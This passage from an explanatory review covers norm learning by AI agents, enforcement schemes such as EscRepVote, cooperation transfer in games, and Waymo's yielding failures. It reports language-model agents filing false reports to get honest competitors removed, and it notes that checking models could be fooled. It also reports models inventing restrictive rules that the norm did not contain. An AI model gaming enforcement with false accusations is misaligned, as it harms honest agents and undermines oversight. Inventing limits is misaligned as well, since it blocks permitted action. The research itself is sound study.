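The most common failure was learning too little from other agents. The models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. A car that learned this way would learn a local give-way custom mainly by breaking it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unsanctioned moves that contradicted this, but dropped the belief only after it was sanctioned itself. Even the better models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps, although breaches and sanctions continued after that.

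The models also added rules that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs and found that 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% repeated the general instructions. Many of the baseless rules concerned areas to avoid, and others concerned queueing, timing or yielding. A model that followed them would hold back in situations the norm did not cover, which an observer could mistake for consideration.

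A language model can infer a familiar norm when the evidence is unclear. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six norms. In one of the other two cases, where the real norm banned the use of a door, it interpreted the pauses as queueing and right of way. This is roughly the reverse of transfer from an imposed rule, since the model inferred a give-way norm that nobody had imposed.

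Li and colleagues tested whether training could help a model pick up norms more easily. They fine-tuned a small model on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. Before training, the model succeeded in none of the tests. The best method trained it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions, and raised its success rate to 13.7%, or about 7 tests in 51. Three other methods achieved between 0% and 3.9%. The trained models still learned almost nothing from watching others. Li and colleagues note that the model was relatively small, so a larger one might benefit more.

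### When agents can make false accusations

In NormGym, the simulation decides who has broken the norm, as it did in the berry games. If agents have to report one another instead, they can also lie. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when language models compete under a system of this kind. They used three simulated environments:

- On a social media platform, marketing agents compete for users' votes and must not make deceptive claims.
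- In a chatbot market, two agents at a time answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer. The norms forbid harmful content and breaches of privacy.
- At a fishery, agents take fish from a shared lake. The norms require honest reporting and sustainable catches.

Half the agents in each population were inclined to misbehave. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some of them on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to the three environments. They prompted others to win at all costs, and some versions of the prompt included a hint or an instruction to misuse the reporting system. The other half had comparable training or prompts without the harmful content. All the agents received the norms in words.

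Under the simplest system, any report permanently removed the accused agent. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, and on the social platform and in the chatbot market they also filed many false reports against competitors. In those two environments, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. At the fishery, bad agents mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt explain that overfishing by others reduced a bad agent's own future catch, whereas in the other two environments it gained from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. Whether agents enforce a norm honestly therefore depends partly on whether breaches hurt them.

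A give-way rule could have the same weakness. If one company's car could have another removed from the road by reporting a failure to yield, it could file false reports to clear the road ahead.

Ye and Steinhardt tried four improvements. The "Checked" system has a small language model examine each report before anyone is removed. "Backfire" also removes an agent whose report fails the check. The remaining two systems keep a reliability score for each agent. In the simpler of these, RepVote, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a score of

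ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused, and the software checks the accused only when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check alone, but one with a record of false reports needs other agents to report the accused too.

An agent could keep a reasonable score under RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its score would still be 12/23, or about 0.52. The other system, EscRepVote, makes every false report count for more than the one before:

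ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, the same agent's score would be 12/178, or about 0.07, so triggering a check would take ten such agents. An honest agent's score falls to 1/3 after a single mistake and can recover.

To compare the systems, Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each removed bad agents while keeping good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. These are the results with the fine-tuned bad agents:

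| System | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations with prompted agents, including these three. Backfire did best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but did worse than chance in the chatbot market above because it removed good agents for honest mistakes. A designer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would do better with EscRepVote.

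Checking reports takes computing time. EscRepVote used less than the Checked system in 8 of the 12 combinations, with differences across all 12 ranging from 37% less to 71% more. It used more in three of the four fishery settings. It still removed some good agents, and in some settings it caught bad ones more slowly. These results measure how accurately the systems enforced the norms, not whether the group ended up better off, for example with more fish in the lake. Ye and Steinhardt warn that a sophisticated agent could try to fool the checking model, which their experiments did not test.

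### Training in one game and testing in another

The fine-tuned agents in that study learned bad habits from one kind of text and showed them in situations their training had not covered. Researchers have begun to use simple games to study whether a willingness to cooperate carries over to new situations as easily.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. The model received moral rewards based either on its actions, as in rule-based ethics, or on their consequences, as in utilitarianism. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had developed earlier. Tennant and colleagues report that certain moral strategies carried over to several other games defined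 by a small payoff table.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to prove that the model had learned anything general. The objection matters for give-way rules, whose central difficulty is getting agents to choose different actions. At a narrow passage one car must go and the other must wait, whereas the best joint result in the prisoner's dilemma has both players choose the same action. A model that had learned always to accommodate would do well in the prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative partner, but two such models would block each other at a narrow passage because both would wait.

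*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may also leave a model open to exploitation by selfish agents.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) provides evidence of more selective behaviour. Its "moral" agent was fine-tuned on example decisions and then tested in four prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves first. The results list three probabilities of cooperating, presumably in the usual order for this game: when moving first, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. In three of the games, these were 100%, 100% and 0%. If so, the agent always cooperated in those games unless the other player had defected. In the fourth game, the probabilities were 90%, 32% and 38%. Only in that game does mutual cooperation earn the pair less in total (45 + 45 = 90) than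 one player defecting alone (90 + 10 = 100). The agent had apparently learned to respond to the payoffs rather than to cooperate in every game.

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) found the widest transfer so far. It fine-tuned a language model only on games played with numbers, with no moral language, and then tested it in interactive environments with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only when the training game was a repeated public goods game. Each member of a group in this game decides how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone, so an individual gains by letting others pay.

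This is much closer to transfer beyond the rule than a change of partner or layout would be, and the numerical training makes it less likely that the model was repeating moral phrases from its fine-tuning. It could still be drawing on moral knowledge from its original training text, which the games had made it more likely to use. That might be good enough for a designer. But a fall in harmful actions does not show that the model yields well, because a model that became overly cautious would also do less harm. A test of yielding would have to include encounters in which the model has priority and waiting would only delay everyone.

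## Yielding by driverless cars on public roads

Driverless taxis share public roads with people, under give-way rules that legislators wrote for human drivers. Most of the evidence on how they yield concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in five parts of the United States at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

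This evidence comes from regulators' files, company statements and news reports, none of which were designed to test a give-way rule. There is no control group of Waymo cars driving the same streets without the rule. Reporting is also selective. School buses with side cameras record the cars that pass them, but there is usually no public record of a car pushing in at an ordinary junction. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so incidents a few months apart may involve cars that behave quite differently.

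Waymo has not made public how much of its cars' yielding is learned and how much engineers coded explicitly. The company's recall filing on school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), mentions a method for predicting what other road users intend to do and "features" that stop a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a post about a power cut, describes how the company designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights. Neither document explains whether the behaviour comes from explicit instructions, a trained neural network or both. The incidents below are therefore evidence of how deployed cars behave under give-way rules, but not of what agents learn from training under such rules.

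### Failing to stay stopped for school buses

According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), all 50 US states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Texas also requires them to remain stopped. It is unusually clear when the rule applies, because the bus's lights and stop arm show when the duty begins and ends.

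The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, close to students who were getting off. The agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo traced one cause to a software release that reached most of its cars in mid-September. The cars already had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements, so a car yielding to a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

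The cars' duty to stay stopped for a school bus that was loading children conflicted with their duty to move out of the way of a bus that needed to get past. A ship faces a similar conflict when it must hold its course for one vessel and turn for another. The regulations for ships don't settle which duty comes first, but the law for the cars was clear, and the software put the duties in the wrong order. The update that Waymo installed between 5 and 17 November stopped the cars from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after all 3,067 affected cars had the new software.

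The violations continued, and the Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year as of 1 December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's count was 24 by mid-January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 for Austin at the end of January, which doesn't quite agree with the earlier count. It also gives nine for Atlanta since May 2025.

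The recall filing explains only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had documented at least 19 violations by the time of the recall. The others may have had different causes, or Waymo may not have been able to match them to the fault.

At least one later violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first oncoming vehicle to halt for a stopped school bus. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the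 bus during the same stop.

The car initially did what the law required, but went wrong when a person incorrectly told it that the rule did not apply. In the simulator that Capasso and colleagues used, the cars always received correct information about who had priority, but on a real street a person or a system has to recognise the situation first. Waymo apparently saw recognition as part of the problem too. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the company met the Austin district in December to review data on the buses' various light patterns.

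On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Violations therefore continued, but the update may still have reduced them. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and the inquiry opened almost a year later, so most incidents could fall in the longer period even at a much lower rate. To estimate the rate, NHTSA would need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update.

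Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If so, the citations stopped about four months after the recall update, and later changes may partly explain why. Some violations may also have gone uncited, and schools close for part of that period, which leaves fewer school buses to yield to.

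The company also claims that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer said that none of these incidents led to a collision and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered, but Waymo's public figure of "thousands" of encounters a week covers the whole country, not just Austin.

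In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, at least until the company could guarantee compliance. This was closer to a hard constraint because it would have prevented violations at those times whatever the software did, but Waymo would have lost fares. The district says Waymo refused.

### The San Francisco power cut

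On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns to cross. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could request a "confirmation check" from a remote worker before crossing, and during the power cut the cars sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind. The cars waited in place for answers, often in the way of other traffic.

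ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled cars. "Stoppages" is probably more accurate, because one car could stall several times and Waymo had only about 2,500 cars across all its cities. On these figures, the cars had roughly one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals they crossed, although some stoppages may have occurred elsewhere.

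SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Waymo told the city that it had about 70 remote workers for a national fleet of some 3,000 cars. An example with invented demand figures shows why that could be enough on an ordinary day and far too few in a power cut. Suppose each moving car in the area without power needs a check every five minutes on average, and each check takes a worker one minute. The 70 workers can handle 70 checks a minute, enough to keep 350 cars moving. Once all the workers are busy, each extra car adds to the number standing still. With 200 cars in the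 area, a car gets its answer in about a minute. With 1,000 cars, only 350 can be moving at any time, and each of the others waits more than nine minutes for its answer.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. This may also have stranded some of them, but a car with no connection could not have added to the surge of requests that Waymo describes. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have had a poor system for prioritizing requests. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. Freeing them might require moving them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

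By Waymo's account, its cars crossed thousands of dark signals by treating them as four-way stops. The company says its confirmation checks dated from its early days, when it had fewer cars, and had worked in smaller power cuts. The system failed when hundreds of cars asked for help at once, because Waymo had no workable procedure for handling that many requests. A test with one learned car among recorded traffic, like the one Capasso and colleagues ran, could not have revealed this problem.

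The stalled cars complied without cooperating. A car that waits at a dark junction never takes anyone's turn, but it blocks everyone behind it.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer checks should mean fewer queues, but they also remove a safeguard when a car really is unsure. Waymo also told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents and begun ranking urgent problems. It's hard to judge how much difference these changes made. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how little the company disclosed at first, and at a hearing in March Waymo still would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

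Since 1 July 2026, California has required operators of driverless cars to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. Days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked the state for new standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Holiday traffic could evidently still bring many cars to a halt together, although it did not test the changes for dark signals.

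### When stopping is the wrong way to yield

Giving way to an ambulance usually means clearing a path for it, so a car that stops whenever it is unsure can block the ambulance. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. An official quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) said that responders resolved the problem quickly and that it did not significantly affect patients' care.

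In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to operators of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The letter, quoted in Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, describes cars blocking ambulances, driving into active emergency scenes and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. The agency asked for proposed solutions by the end of that month, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026), but it did not set out specific penalties.

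There are also reports that the problem has grown. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* relays a *Wired* account in which officials in Austin and San Francisco said the cars had improved and then regressed. These officials are best placed to notice a change, but they mostly see the encounters that go wrong, and a growing fleet would produce more of those even if each car behaved as well as before.

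The recall filing gives no support for connecting this with the school-bus recall. Waymo describes a change for stopped school buses with active signals, and NHTSA's letter was about several companies' cars. Still, a car that is less ready to move out of a bus's way might also be less ready to move for an ambulance, so a designer who strengthens one form of yielding should test the other as well.

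### Pedestrians and cars that always yield

The urban-planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that people would take advantage of driverless cars. He treats a pedestrian and an approaching car as players in a game of Chicken. A human driver may be distracted, drunk or aggressive, and many pedestrians wait because they can't be certain that the car will stop. A driverless car is cautious and obeys the law, so once pedestrians know this, they can step out whenever they like and the car has to stop.

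A simple example illustrates how reliable a car has to be before this happens. Suppose crossing first is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit is worth −1,000. If the car fails to stop with probability q, stepping out is worth (1 − q) − 1,000q on average, which is positive only when q is below about 0.1%. The pedestrian would therefore wait for a human driver who stops 99% of the time, but step out in front of a car that practically never fails to stop. The required stopping rate of about 99.9% is far above the 79% at the narrow passage because a collision is much worse for a person on foot.

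Millard-Ball concludes that city streets may become friendlier to pedestrians, but that driverless cars may be so slow in busy areas that fewer people want to use them. The argument depends on pedestrians recognising a driverless car and trusting it to stop. Waymo encourages that trust by publicising its safety record. It told CBS News that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do.

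An operator can respond by making its cars less accommodating, and Waymo's cars seem to have changed in this way. Bindley (2025), in *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that a Waymo car used to wait if it reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, and would reliably let in a driver trying to get around a left-turning car. Bindley writes that the cars have since become impatient with pedestrians and bend traffic laws, and compares them to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of.

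Some of the earlier yielding seems to have gone beyond what the rules required, since drivers don't generally have to let others in. It could have come from training under give-way rules, a general setting for caution or an explicit instruction, and it is impossible to tell which. It did not last once the cars were competing for space in city traffic. This fits the theoretical prediction that yielding tends to disappear when it puts the agent at a disadvantage and nothing enforces it, although here the company may have removed it directly.

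Bindley's account supports the claim that constant yielding puts a car at a disadvantage. It is weaker evidence for Millard-Ball's main prediction, because it describes a change in the cars and includes no measure of how pedestrians behaved. Researchers could test the prediction directly by filming the same crossings and counting how often people step out in front of Waymo cars and in front of cars with human drivers, at similar distances and speeds. Repeating the count after a software update that made the cars more assertive would show whether pedestrians had noticed the change. Assertiveness can deter pedestrians only if they doubt that the car will stop, and a company can't create much doubt without bluffing or accepting more risk.
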